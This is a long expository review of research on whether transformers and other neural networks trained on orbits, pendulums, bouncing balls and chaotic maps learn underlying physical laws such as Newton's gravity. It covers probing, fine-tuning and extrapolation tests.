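Vafa and colleagues evidently saw part of the problem, because they made the third test easier in two ways. One was to include two labeled points from every test orbit in the training data. The masses are constant along an orbit, so only the distance changes from point to point, and one label is enough in principle to find the force anywhere else on the orbit. If the force is 8 at a distance of 1, the product GMm is 8, and the force at a distance of 2 must be 8/4 = 2.

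This makes the answer possible to work out. A physicist would have the labeled force and the new position in view together, but the network was trained on the two labels mixed in with those of thousands of other orbits. It had to store something like the planet's mass in its weights, then recognize the orbit at test time and retrieve that number. Because this tests memory as well as physics, a network could fail even if it had learned the inverse-square law.

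The second aid was to test only on the 5,000 points whose states were closest to those in the training data, so that the network never had to extrapolate far. But the researchers measured closeness by ordinary distance between states. Unless they rescaled the numbers first, the planet's mass hardly affected that distance, because masses can differ by at most 0.001 while positions can differ by tens of AU. Two states could then count as neighbors even if the forces differed a thousandfold.

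### Two bodies of similar mass

A variant of the experiment answers the objection more directly. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on ten million two-body systems, with each body's mass between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses. They recorded positions relative to the center of mass, the point around which both bodies move.

In such a system the masses do leave a trace. The heavier body stays closer to the center of mass, in exact proportion, so that

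m₁ / m₂ = r₂ / r₁

where r₁ and r₂ are the two distances from the center. Kepler's third law gives the total. In units of AU, years and solar masses,

m₁ + m₂ = a³ / T²

where a is the average separation and T the period. For example, if two bodies 1 AU apart take ten years to complete an orbit, their masses add up to 1/100. If one is 0.25 AU from the center and the other 0.75 AU, their masses are 0.0075 and 0.0025.

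The researchers also changed the probe for this model. They fine-tuned it on two labeled points from each sequence and tested it on the rest of the same sequences, which should make constants such as masses easier to capture. The result was still far from the oracle's. PySR's formula for the predicted forces was

F ∝ m₁ / e^r

This formula is less absurd than the cosines, since the force grows with one of the masses and falls with distance. But the formula leaves out the other mass, and the force falls much too fast. It drops by a factor of about 8,000 between distances of 1 and 10, instead of the factor of 100 that Newton's law gives.

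The variant removes the objection in principle, but many of its systems would still give only faint evidence of their masses. Vafa and colleagues made the central pull hundreds of times weaker but kept the other settings, including separations of up to 42 AU. At a typical separation of 21 AU, two bodies with a total mass of 0.01 take about 960 years to complete an orbit. If the 1,000 observations are divided equally between the bodies, a sequence of weekly observations covers less than ten years. In that time, each body's path bends away from a straight line by about 0.02 AU, or one and a half bins. The ratio of the masses would still be easy to see, but their total would not. Sequences with observations six months apart cover about a quarter of such an orbit, which is long enough to show the total mass clearly.

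The hidden mass therefore considerably weakens the evidence from the five formulas and somewhat weakens the two-body result. It doesn't affect the arrows, because the scaling removed the masses from them. The arrows are better evidence that the network's knowledge of orbits did not carry over to forces, although they are less striking than a law made of nested cosines.

### Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or overwrite it?

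All three tests measured the network after fine-tuning, which can overwrite what the weights encoded before. For the arrows, the network went through 10,000 updates on roughly 80 labels, with a learning rate (the size of each update) a third as high as in the original training. That could be enough to fit the labels by a shortcut and damage a useful representation in the process. Vafa and colleagues partly guarded against this by keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out points.

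*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) examined networks trained on simulations of turbulent gas, a red supergiant star and a supernova. It argues that full fine-tuning with inductive bias probes "can systematically mislead," as can nonlinear probes and fine-tuning of the last layer alone. Its own, less invasive method recovered a relation between energy and pressure, E ≈ 1.5P, from the turbulence network. But in the supernova example the invasive methods gave high accuracy, so the risk there seems to have been that they would find physics the network had not learned. A defense of the orbit network would require the opposite error, in which a test misses physics the network has learned.

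Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning did not create the weakness. Liu and colleagues examined the released orbit model without changing it. A linear probe recovered even the planet's coordinates from the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent each bin) with an R² of only about 0.86, which is low for the quantity the model was trained to predict. However, a high R² for force would not have shown that the model uses Newton's law. Liu and colleagues could read the force with an R² of about 0.9 from one of their own transformers, even though that transformer mainly fits ellipses.

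Two controls that take little compute would help. The first freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new output layer, which leaves the layers below unchanged. The second trains a transformer with random initial weights on the same labels. Vafa and colleagues ran this second control for the line and for Othello, but they do not report it for orbits. If the pretrained network did better than the random one on forces, it would have learned something useful about them, even if its force arrows were poor.

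They have a reasonable reply to the whole objection. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a small dataset and returns predictions, because people use such models as starting points for new tasks. If fine-tuning destroys a network's knowledge of gravity, that knowledge is of little use to someone who fine-tunes it. This reply supports the claim that the network does not apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks, but not the stronger claim that it contains no Newtonian mechanics. The stronger claim matters to a researcher who wants to extract knowledge from the network.

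### Three language models in 2025

The model's small size might also explain why it doesn't appear to use Newton's law. The Algorithmic Bridge points out that the model is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models, and that a much larger one might succeed. Nobody has reported training such a model on these orbits. But there is no obvious reason to expect a larger model to start computing forces, because the small one already predicts orbits almost perfectly with no sign of computing them.

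Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three large language models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, said that the planet orbited a sun at the origin, and gave an "outcome" for ten of the positions. Each outcome was the size of the force, but the prompt did not say so. The model had to fill in the rest. They repeated this for five solar systems, which gave 2,250 predictions per model.

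The task here could be done without knowing the hidden mass, because the prompt included labeled points. The example prompt printed in the paper shows how. At the position (−26.06, −7.01), the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared distance from the sun is 728.3, so their product is 0.0212. A second labeled point gives the same product to within 0.05%. The last position, (−20.28, −15.66), has a squared distance of 656.5, so its outcome should be 0.0212/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Anyone who guesses that the outcome might be a gravitational force can fill in the whole list this way.

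Most of the predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues also ran a symbolic regression on them, which gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4. Vafa (2025) noted in a thread announcing the paper that these models' training had explicitly included Newton's laws. They could have written down the formula, so the test measured whether they would recognize that it applied to an unlabeled column of numbers and then carry out hundreds of calculations correctly.

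The three formulas are weak evidence about how the models produced their predictions. The five solar systems supply only five pairs of masses, and many formulas can fit five cases. In two of the systems, the true force changes by only a few percent over the whole record, while it differs between systems by a factor of up to about 15. A model that output one constant per system would capture most of the variation, and a search that favors short formulas could easily return one that omits distance. Vafa and colleagues report no oracle for this test, and they acknowledge that the small number of systems may explain why the formulas were so simple.

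Some accounts misdescribe this part of the experiment. The prompt gave the language models the trajectories, and nobody asked them to predict any, but The Algorithmic Bridge writes that they predicted the trajectories accurately and then made up strange laws. The same article says that the orbit model's predictions do not generalize to unseen solar systems, which is true of its force predictions but not of its orbit predictions.

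Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test on newer models, and the 2025 result says little about what they can do. The closest recent evidence comes from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which language models run experiments in simulated worlds and then write down the law as a program. In a gravity world, after up to 16 rounds of experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the acceleration of a particle as

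a = −(p₁ / 2πp₂) r / |r|²

where p₁ is a property of the attracting body, p₂ is a property of the particle and r is the arrow between them. The pull falls off as 1/r, and the model explained that this is the natural counterpart of Newton's gravity in a flat, two-dimensional world. It had not simply repeated the textbook inverse square. The particle's own property also stays in the equation, because it acts as inertia without adding to the pull, so experiments in that world can reveal it. The model in this benchmark knew that it was looking for a law and could choose its own experiments. The three models of 2025 had ten unexplained numbers and one orbit at a time.

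## Why did the orbit model miss Newton's law, and what changes that?

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but gave poor forces after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues propose a three-part explanation. First, dividing space into bins hides which positions are close together. Second, continuous coordinates avoid that problem but let prediction errors build up, unless training prepares the network for them. Third, a long record of past positions leads a network to encode ellipses instead of forces. Liu's team examined the released orbit model only for the first part. For the other two, they trained their own networks on simpler data, with one planet and a sun that never moves or changes mass.

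### Neighboring positions with unrelated vectors

In the orbit model, each bin's embedding was a vector of 768 numbers, initialized at random. At the start of training, the embeddings of two adjacent bins were therefore as unrelated as those of two bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network had to learn the order of the bins from the orbits.

The embeddings captured position only roughly. A linear probe of them reached an R² of about 0.86, while even random embeddings would score about 0.11 because the probe can adjust 768 weights to match 7,000 bins. When Liu and colleagues passed a circular orbit through the probe, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant. The probe could recover a point's quadrant fairly well, but not its position within the quadrant.

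To find out what a better map requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves, with 100 points per wave and the range of values divided into V bins. The quality of the map followed a simple law:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^1.33

where D is the number of training tokens. They fitted this law to networks with 64 to 1,024 bins and 6,400 to 102,400 tokens. For 256 bins and 25,600 tokens, it gives

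0.52 × 25,600^(−1.15) × 256^1.33 ≈ 0.007

or an R² of 0.993. With 1,024 bins and the same data, 1 − R² rises to 0.045. Doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Longer embeddings helped only up to a length of about eight numbers.

However, the law can't explain the orbit model's poor map. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts a 1 − R² of about one ten-millionth, but the measured value is 0.14. Liu and colleagues saw the beginning of this discrepancy when they used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, and the gains from more data slowed markedly. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more, but that would be too coarse for the solar system, because each bin would be 0.78 AU wide and the earth's whole orbit would span about three of them.

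Liu and colleagues call a poor map of space a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, since a network can't compute a force without the distance. This seems too strong, because the orbit model's next-step predictions were typically off by half a bin, so the network must represent fine differences in position somewhere. The probe covered only the embeddings, and Liu and colleagues grant that the map could exist in a nonlinear form. Their result shows that the network started from a bad description of space, but later layers may have built a better one.

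### Adding noise to the past

The alternative to bins is regression, where the network receives coordinates as ordinary numbers and training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. To find out why, Liu and colleagues simulated elliptical orbits with semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities up to 0.8, in units where GM = 1. Each record has 100 positions spaced 0.2 time units apart, which covers at least one full orbit because the longest orbit takes 17.8 time units.

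A trained network received 50 positions and generated the next 50. Its first predictions were good, but the errors grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The errors grew because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and a network trained only on exact positions hasn't been trained to correct errors. Using bins limits this growth because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of positions.

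The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target. Noise with a typical size of 0.1, which is 5% to 20% of the semi-major axis, worked best. Errors still built up with less noise, and more noise hid the orbit.

Liu and colleagues then compared regression at its best noise level with classification at its best number of bins. Regression had the lower error for every amount of training data they tried. Without noise, regression could do worse than classification when training data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues chose bins.

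Bins do not prevent every kind of drift. In *Physics 2* (2026), a short study by Ziming Liu, a transformer trained on binned circular motion followed the circle correctly for a few steps. After that, its predictions jumped around the circle, so the radius was still about right but the timing was wrong. The model generated 90 points after an initial 10, while its training sequences had only 50, so the extra length may have contributed.

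### Two past positions or a hundred

Two successive positions give a good estimate of a planet's state, so Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions their regression transformers could use, from two to 100. They then used linear probes to look for two groups of quantities. One was the size of the force and its x and y components, and the other was the ellipse's semi-major and semi-minor axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector.

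This vector points from the sun toward the planet's closest approach, and its length is GM times the eccentricity. It therefore gives both the orientation of the ellipse and how elongated it is. For a planet at (x, y) with velocity (u, w), at distance r from the sun, its components are

A₁ = wL − GM x/r

A₂ = −uL − GM y/r

where L = xw − yu is the angular momentum per unit of the planet's mass. Take GM = 1, a semi-major axis of 1 and an eccentricity of 0.5. At its closest approach, the planet is at (0.5, 0) and w = 1.732, so L = 0.866 and A₁ = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. At the far end of the orbit, it is at (−1.5, 0) and w = −0.577, so A₁ = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 again. Under an inverse-square pull from a single sun, the vector stays the same all the way around.

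The table gives the approximate R² of the probes, taken from whichever layer gave the best result.

| Quantities | Two past positions | 100 past positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these two extremes, the force scores fall and the ellipse scores rise steadily as the window gets longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that short windows produce Newtonian models and long windows produce Keplerian ones.

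In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), his commentary on the study, Ziming Liu says that Vafa and colleagues' transformer had learned a Keplerian model. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from the new networks, and the study doesn't report searching the released orbit model for ellipse parameters.

The long-window network also made better predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its being more resistant to noise, and a rough calculation supports that explanation. Without any force, a planet's next position would be 2r(t) − r(t − Δt). If each of the two positions has an independent error of typical size s, this estimate has an error of about 2.2s. With errors of 0.1, that is 0.22, while gravity shifts a planet at distance 1 by only 0.04 in one step. A network that fits a curve through 100 positions can average out much of the error.

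The same reasoning suggests another possible explanation for the original failure, one that Liu and colleagues do not discuss. In the weekly sequences of the original data, the sun's pull shifts the earth by about 0.0145 AU per step, or almost exactly one bin. For a planet 10 AU from the sun, the shift is a hundredth of a bin. Two or three binned positions therefore contain almost no information about the pull. The network needed a long stretch of orbit to predict well, so fitting a curve was a better strategy than computing forces from the last few positions.

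Transformers may also have difficulty computing the force-free part of the motion. In *Physics 1* (2026), Liu trained a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence, to compute this part, 2x(t) − x(t − 1). The layer learned only an approximation, because it takes a weighted average with positive weights and the formula needs weights of opposite sign. This is weak evidence about the orbit model, because a full transformer has several attention heads in parallel, and one could supply 2x(t) and another −x(t − 1).

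### Did the short-window network discover gravity?

Liu and colleagues say that a short window forces a model to "abandon curve-fitting and discover Newtonian force representations." The window itself provides much of what the model is said to discover. A network that receives only r(t) and r(t − Δt) has to compute the next position from those two, which is the form a second-order law of motion takes in discrete steps. Gruver and colleagues had found that second-order structure was the assumption that helped prediction most.

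The high score for force could also follow from accurate prediction, without any computation of a force. For a short time step,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration. The acceleration is therefore close to a weighted sum of the two inputs and the next position. If a linear probe can read all three positions from the same activations, it can read the acceleration too. This objection is an inference from the design of the study, and nobody seems to have published it as a criticism.

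*The Observer Effect in World Models* gives related theoretical support. For networks that predict by adding a correction to the current state, it derives an upper limit on the error of a linear probe for the change in a physical quantity. The limit is low when the network predicts well, the time step is short and the quantity is not too nonlinear. If accurate prediction is enough to make the probe succeed, the probe's success adds little to what the prediction error already shows, though the paper treats a successful probe as evidence that the network has learned the physics.

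The orbits determine how much of the probe's R² of 0.999 this formula explains. For a circular orbit of radius 1, the formula gives an acceleration of 0.997 instead of 1. On the smallest and most elongated orbit in the data, the planet passes the sun at a distance of 0.1, where the true acceleration is 100 and the formula gives only 19. R² depends heavily on such large values. If the probe's test data included many close passes, the network must have encoded something better than this difference between positions.

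A quick control would be to fit the force directly to the two inputs and the predicted next position, without using the network's activations. If this fit also reached 0.999, the probe's result would be evidence only that the network predicts accurately. A second control would check whether the force becomes readable in an earlier layer than the predicted position. If it does, the network probably computes the force as an intermediate step. A third control would be to probe an untrained network. With the sun fixed and GM always 1, the force depends only on the planet's position, so a probe might be able to reconstruct it from the hundreds of random functions of that position that an untrained network computes.

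Researchers could also intervene on the activations. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, replaced the component of a network's activations that encoded a quantity with the value from another state, then checked whether the prediction changed to match. As controls, they repeated the swap with random directions and with probes fitted to shuffled labels. In a network trained to predict a pendulum's next state, a probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but swapping the energy had practically no effect on the prediction, so the network encoded the energy without using it.

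This swap could give a misleading pass for force. Liao and Cao warn that when a quantity is close to a weighted sum of the outputs, changing it moves the prediction for purely algebraic reasons. Acceleration is related to the next position in this way. A better test would replace the encoded distance of a planet at 1 with that of a planet at 2, leaving its direction and velocity unchanged. A network that uses Newton's law should then predict a pull one quarter as strong.

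The short window would not solve the original problem, because the stars in the original data differed in mass. Two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly a star pulls on its planet, so the network would have to guess the star's mass. Three exact positions would be enough, because they give an acceleration, and multiplying that by the squared distance gives GM. A two-position window also doesn't rule out a network that uses ellipses. If the star's mass is known, astronomers can usually calculate the orbit from two positions and the time between them.

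Liu and colleagues' probes show that the length of the window strongly affects what a network encodes. They did not extract an equation from the short-window network. They also did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original model had failed, so it is unknown whether the short-window network would learn forces from a few labeled examples.

### Better forecasts without forces

Two other studies from 2026 revisited Vafa and colleagues' task and disagree about what a linear probe finds. In a rerun of the orbit experiment, *The Observer Effect* reports that a probe on the unchanged network recovered the inverse-square relation, with a correlation above 0.90 on orbits outside the training range. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. Fine-tuning had led the network to rely on constants such as mass and to discard speed and distance, which vary along the orbit. If this also happened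 in the original model, the fine-tuning used to test it was at least partly responsible for its poor force predictions.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found almost no readable acceleration. They kept the 7,000 bins and the long window, trained on 100,000 single-planet systems, and probed four versions of the network that predict a planet's motion relative to its star. The probes' squared errors were about 99% of those from always guessing zero. However, a few tight orbits could dominate this score, because separations in the data ranged from about 0.3 to 32 AU, which alone makes the acceleration vary by a factor of about 11,000. The two studies also used different networks and measures, so settling the disagreement would require testing both networks with the same probe.

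Christou and colleagues improved the forecasts by training the network to also output the planet's angular momentum (L), which it didn't use when forecasting. The average squared error over 128 future steps fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², and the error fell in each of three training runs. Angular momentum is closely tied to Kepler's second law, since a planet sweeps out area at a rate of L/2. Training on the force instead gave an average error of 4.88 AU², but the runs varied too much to conclude much from this.

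They also repeated a version of the fine-tuning test, with 25 force labels for each of 16 orbits. They scored each predicted arrow by the cosine of its angle to the true force, so 1 means a perfect direction. The ordinary network averaged 0.337, and the best version averaged 0.544. The best version predicted motion relative to the star, and its training tied changes in its internal summary of a planet to the planet's movement. This is a real gain, but it comes from a single pretraining run, and the network only had to point the arrow at the star.

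### A third body

Ziming Liu argues that a Keplerian model is a valid world model with a narrower range than a Newtonian one. He compares it to a person catching a ball, who predicts the ball's path well without solving equations of motion. The claim holds for one light planet orbiting one star, because Kepler's laws and Newton's give the same motion in that case.

Some data fit more than one force law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes an object that moves in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1. Either an inverse-square pull or a spring-like pull, proportional to distance, can produce this motion. No recording of the circle, however long or exact, can distinguish the two laws. Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 can, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. The orbits in Ziming Liu and colleagues' data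 cover distances from 0.1 to 3.6, which is enough to rule out the spring-like law. Their long-window network favored ellipses even though its data could have revealed the force law.

The difference between Kepler and Newton becomes important when a third body joins the system. Suppose it has mass m₃ and position s. The planet's acceleration is then

r'' = −GM r/|r|³ − Gm₃ (r − s)/|r − s|³

Newton's law can be extended to the new body by applying the same formula again, but a fixed ellipse can't account for that body's pull. At their closest, Jupiter pulls on Saturn with about 0.5% of the sun's force, so Saturn gradually departs from any ellipse fitted to its past positions. Astronomers can still describe the orbit as an ellipse whose axes and Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector slowly change, but they need the force to calculate how fast. The original simulation left out such pulls, so every orbit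 in the model's data fit an ellipse.

The short-window network would also fail if a third body were added, because its only inputs are two positions of one planet and its weights encode the pull of one particular sun. Researchers could compare the two kinds of network fairly by giving both the third body's position and fine-tuning them on a few examples. A network that computes a force between two bodies should need fewer examples, because it could apply the same computation to the new pair. Ziming Liu proposes training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, and restricting some attention heads to the recent past while others attend to the whole history.

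## Does correct extrapolation show that a law was learned?

An orbit predictor that only fits ellipses fails when a third body joins the system. Many researchers generalize from cases like this and treat success far from the training data as the sign that a network has learned a law. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, reason this way about video generators. The argument has two premises:

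1. A law holds everywhere, so a network that has learned it predicts correctly far from its training data.
2. A network that only interpolates, filling in between training examples, predicts correctly only near them.

People conclude from this that a network has learned the law if it predicts correctly far from its training data, and that it hasn't if it fails there. The first conclusion depends on the claim about interpolators and the second on the claim about laws, but both claims have exceptions.

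### Balls that change speed

Kang and colleagues trained video generators from scratch, so that no earlier training could have shown them similar scenes. The simulated videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. A model received the first three frames, which are enough to show each ball's speed, and generated the rest. A program then measured the balls' speeds in the generated video.

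For constant-speed motion, the largest of the main models had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos from the training range. This is almost perfect, since the measuring program alone has an error of 0.010. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce this error. A mid-sized model had an error of 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

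The law here is simple, since the ball keeps its speed, but the models often changed that speed. In one experiment, the training speeds were 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When the first frames showed a ball with a speed between these ranges, the model tended to make it slow or fast, like the balls it had trained on. So a case can lie between the extremes of the training data and still be too far from any example for the model to get it right. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model got most of the missing speeds right. For collisions, the errors stayed small when training examples surrounded the missing combinations of speeds, and grew large for combinations outside the range of the training examples.

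Kang and colleagues conclude that their models imitate the closest training case. They trained a model on balls with speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, including mirrored videos in which the balls moved the other way. When the model continued a video of a slower ball, the ball sometimes reversed direction. Copying the nearest velocity can't explain this, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. The model may instead have matched frames by how they look, and a slow ball's direction is hard to see in the frames.

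They also tested which features determine the match. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. In similar tests, color took priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape. This is good evidence that these models did not apply a general law of motion to new cases.

### A law that is right only locally

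A network that contains the right law can also fail on new cases, because it computes an approximation to the law that can be accurate in one range and poor elsewhere.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied an idealized, infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network. They proved that, far from the training data, its output approaches a straight line along any straight path away from the origin, and the error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In ordinary networks, they found that a straight line fit the output just outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

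Suppose a ReLU network computes the force 1/r² perfectly for distances from 1 to 10, and beyond that continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. At r = 10 the force is 0.01 and the slope is −2/r³, or −0.002. The predicted force is then

0.01 − 0.002(r − 10)

which reaches zero at r = 15. At r = 20 it is −0.01, so the network predicts a repulsion where the true force is an attraction of 0.0025. But if researchers ran symbolic regression on the network's outputs between 1 and 10, they would get 1/r². The network contains the law in the sense that matters for extraction, and it fails the extrapolation test badly.

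A different choice of inputs can prevent this. A network that continues straight lines would extrapolate an inverse-square law correctly with the logarithms that Lemos and colleagues used for the solar system. More generally, Xu and colleagues found that graph networks extrapolated well on several tasks, including the motion of interacting bodies, when the researchers built the necessary nonlinear step into the design or the inputs. In such cases, the extrapolation is partly due to the researchers' choices.

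The dark-matter study by Cranmer and colleagues gives a real example of an extracted formula that extrapolates better than its network. The data were 215,854 simulated clumps of dark matter, called halos. The quantity to predict was the overdensity δ, the amount by which the density around a halo exceeds the average, divided by the average. The extracted formula was

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆|rᵢ − rⱼ|)^C₇)

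where Mᵢ is the halo's mass, the sum runs over its neighbors, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. Heavy neighbors count for more and distant ones for less.

They then repeated the work without the densest 20% of halos, those with δ above 1. The new network yielded a formula of the same form, and they fitted its constants to the same reduced data. The average errors were:

| Model | Halos used in training | Withheld dense halos |
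| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network did worse than the formula on the dense halos, even though the formula was extracted from it. The network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by 10%.

The formula's advantage on the withheld halos does not show that it is a law. Nobody knows a true formula for this problem, so there is nothing to compare it with. Its advantage may come partly from having only seven adjustable constants, which keeps it from fitting biases in the training data as closely as a flexible network can. Choosing the training halos by their density creates such a bias. Suppose that halos with certain masses and neighbors have an overdensity of 0.8 half of the time and 1.2 the other half. If only those at 0.8 remain in the training data, a flexible network learns to predict 0.8 for all of them.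 Testing the simpler, hand-designed formula on the same withheld halos would help show whether any short formula does well there.

The Lorenz experiment by Tan and colleagues had a similar result, and its true law is known. The equations extracted from the central part of the network had nearly twice the network's squared error on the single long trajectory it trained on. But they had substantially lower error than the network on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, even though they contain terms that the true equations lack.

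The network trained on a single trajectory, which stays close to the Lorenz attractor, the butterfly-shaped region where the motion settles, while random starting points can lie far from it. This is a more likely problem than the one Tan and colleagues suggest, that the network overfitted the trajectory and learned piecewise rules, because its error was just as low on a later stretch of the trajectory that it had not trained on. *Deep learning of dynamics and signal-noise decomposition with time-stepping constraints* (2018) had already described this problem with Lorenz data. A network could follow the motion near the attractor for a long time, but networks of different designs disagreed away from their data.

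The search settings also favored the extracted equations. Tan and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the true equations use no other operations. The network's central part used ReLU units, whose output becomes linear outside the range of the training data. So the extracted equations could extrapolate better just because they belonged to the same family as the true ones. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) recommends combining symbolic models with large networks for problems like these.

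### A law without the right starting state

A model's prediction can also fail because it starts from the wrong state. To predict a pendulum's motion, a model needs the pendulum's starting position and velocity as well as the law. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested the starting state and the law separately. They took six large video models, already trained on other videos, and trained them further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling.

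A pendulum swings more slowly when it swings wider. If T₀ is its period for very small swings and θ is the largest angle in radians, then

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16)

The exact period increases by 7.1% as the amplitude rises from 10° to 60°. The training data contained little evidence of this, because most of the swings were small. The nonlinear part of the motion made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

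Li and colleagues released the simulated lamp from various angles without any shaking. When they gave one model, Hunyuan, a single frame of the lamp at 60°, the lamp stayed still in all 40 attempts. When they gave it two seconds of a swing ending in the same position, the lamp swung, and its period increased with the angle as it should. The single-frame test alone would suggest that Hunyuan hadn't learned how a pendulum moves.

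With this history, five of the six models reproduced the effect, with median values from 60% to 132% of the true increase in the period. To check whether the models were copying the period from the history, the researchers replaced it with a swing whose period did not depend on the angle. The effect weakened only slightly. From a single frame, only Wan reproduced the effect, and only in three of four sets of runs.

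This explanation works less well for the constant-speed balls, because Kang and colleagues gave the models three frames. The models could still have misestimated an unfamiliar speed, so one would need to check whether the speed can be decoded from their activations before concluding that they lacked the law.

Li and colleagues also found evidence that the models were not copying the nearest training case. The training lamps were equivalent to simple pendulums 0.81 to 1.51 meters long. When they tested lamps equivalent to 0.70 and 1.76 meters, the motion generated by Wan, Hunyuan and a third model, Helios, always matched a length below 0.81 meters for the shorter lamp and above 1.51 meters for the longer one. Copying the nearest training lamp would have given exactly 0.81 or 1.51 meters.

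However, nobody knows how new these lamps were to the models, whose earlier training probably included many swinging objects. Li and colleagues trained two other models on the lamp videos without the pretrained video generator. Their error on validation cases was about half of Wan's, but their fitted lengths extrapolated in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan's extrapolated in all 36. The earlier training therefore made a large difference to extrapolation, and the test lamps may have been well within the range of what Wan had already seen.

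### Right answers without the law

An interpolator sometimes happens to be right far from its training data. A ReLU network continues in a straight line outside its training range, so it can extrapolate a linear law if its training data cover all directions, as Xu and colleagues proved. They also found that networks with tanh units could extrapolate the tanh function but not other functions. A model that fits an ellipse to a planet's orbit can predict the planet's position far into the future without computing any force.

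A test far beyond the data can make a model look correct even when it has missed how the system behaves. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that train on a large collection of tables and then fill in missing entries in new ones. Each model was given 200 exact positions of a damped oscillator between times 0 and 2 and asked for its position up to time 6. All four lost the oscillation soon after time 2 and settled to a constant. Two of them settled toward zero, where the real oscillator also ends up, so they would have looked nearly perfect in a test that covered only very late times.

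One of the models, TabICLv2, gave a spread of likely values with waves in it, but a test of the waves' timing did not support the idea that it had partly learned the oscillation. Tenachi and colleagues compared the spread with the true curve shifted in time by 201 different amounts. The unshifted curve would have fitted best if the model had learned the timing, but it ranked 98th.

The same study covered 316 physical equations. For each one, the researchers drew training points from a box of input values and test points from outside that box, but within a surrounding box twice as wide in every direction. For example, if two inputs ranged from 1 to 3 in training, they ranged from 0 to 4 in the test, with at least one of them outside 1 to 3. TabPFN-3, the best of the four models, ranked ahead of six conventional methods in most conditions.

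TabPFN-3 kept its lead outside the training box, but the lead was small. Among 26 combinations of models and settings, it had an average rank of 8.47 with the largest tables, compared with 9.85 for the best conventional method. A model can rank well and still predict poorly, and Tenachi and colleagues describe the models as "converging on a common failure" outside the box. They also found no sign that the models used physical units to simplify the problems. They conclude that these models interpolate physics well without containing it.

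The strongest case for extrapolation comes from *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), a study of small transformers. One of its systems is the logistic map, which computes each new value of x from the last:

x_next = r x(1 − x)

For r between 2 and 3, x settles at a single value, such as 0.6 when r = 2.5. Just above r = 3, it alternates between two values. As r increases further, it cycles through 4, 8, 16 and more values, and eventually becomes chaotic. The researchers trained a transformer with 8,304 weights only on values of r from 2 to 3. When they fed its predictions back into it at larger r, it reproduced the doublings up to cycles of 128 values, as well as the chaos.

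The ranges of r between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.6692, known as the Feigenbaum constant. The transformer's factor was 4.6687. This close match isn't evidence for the formula rx(1 − x) in particular, because a large class of maps has the same constant, including r sin(πx), which was also tested. The values of r at which the doublings happen give more information about the specific map.

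The extrapolation was also less extreme than it looks. The starting values of x covered the whole range from 0 to 1, so the transformer only had to extrapolate to new values of r. For a given x, the next value is proportional to r. When x = 0.5, the next value is 0.5 at r = 2, 0.75 at r = 3 and 1 at r = 4. A network that continued this straight line would get every step about right, and repeating the steps would produce the doublings and the chaos. The sine map is also linear in r.

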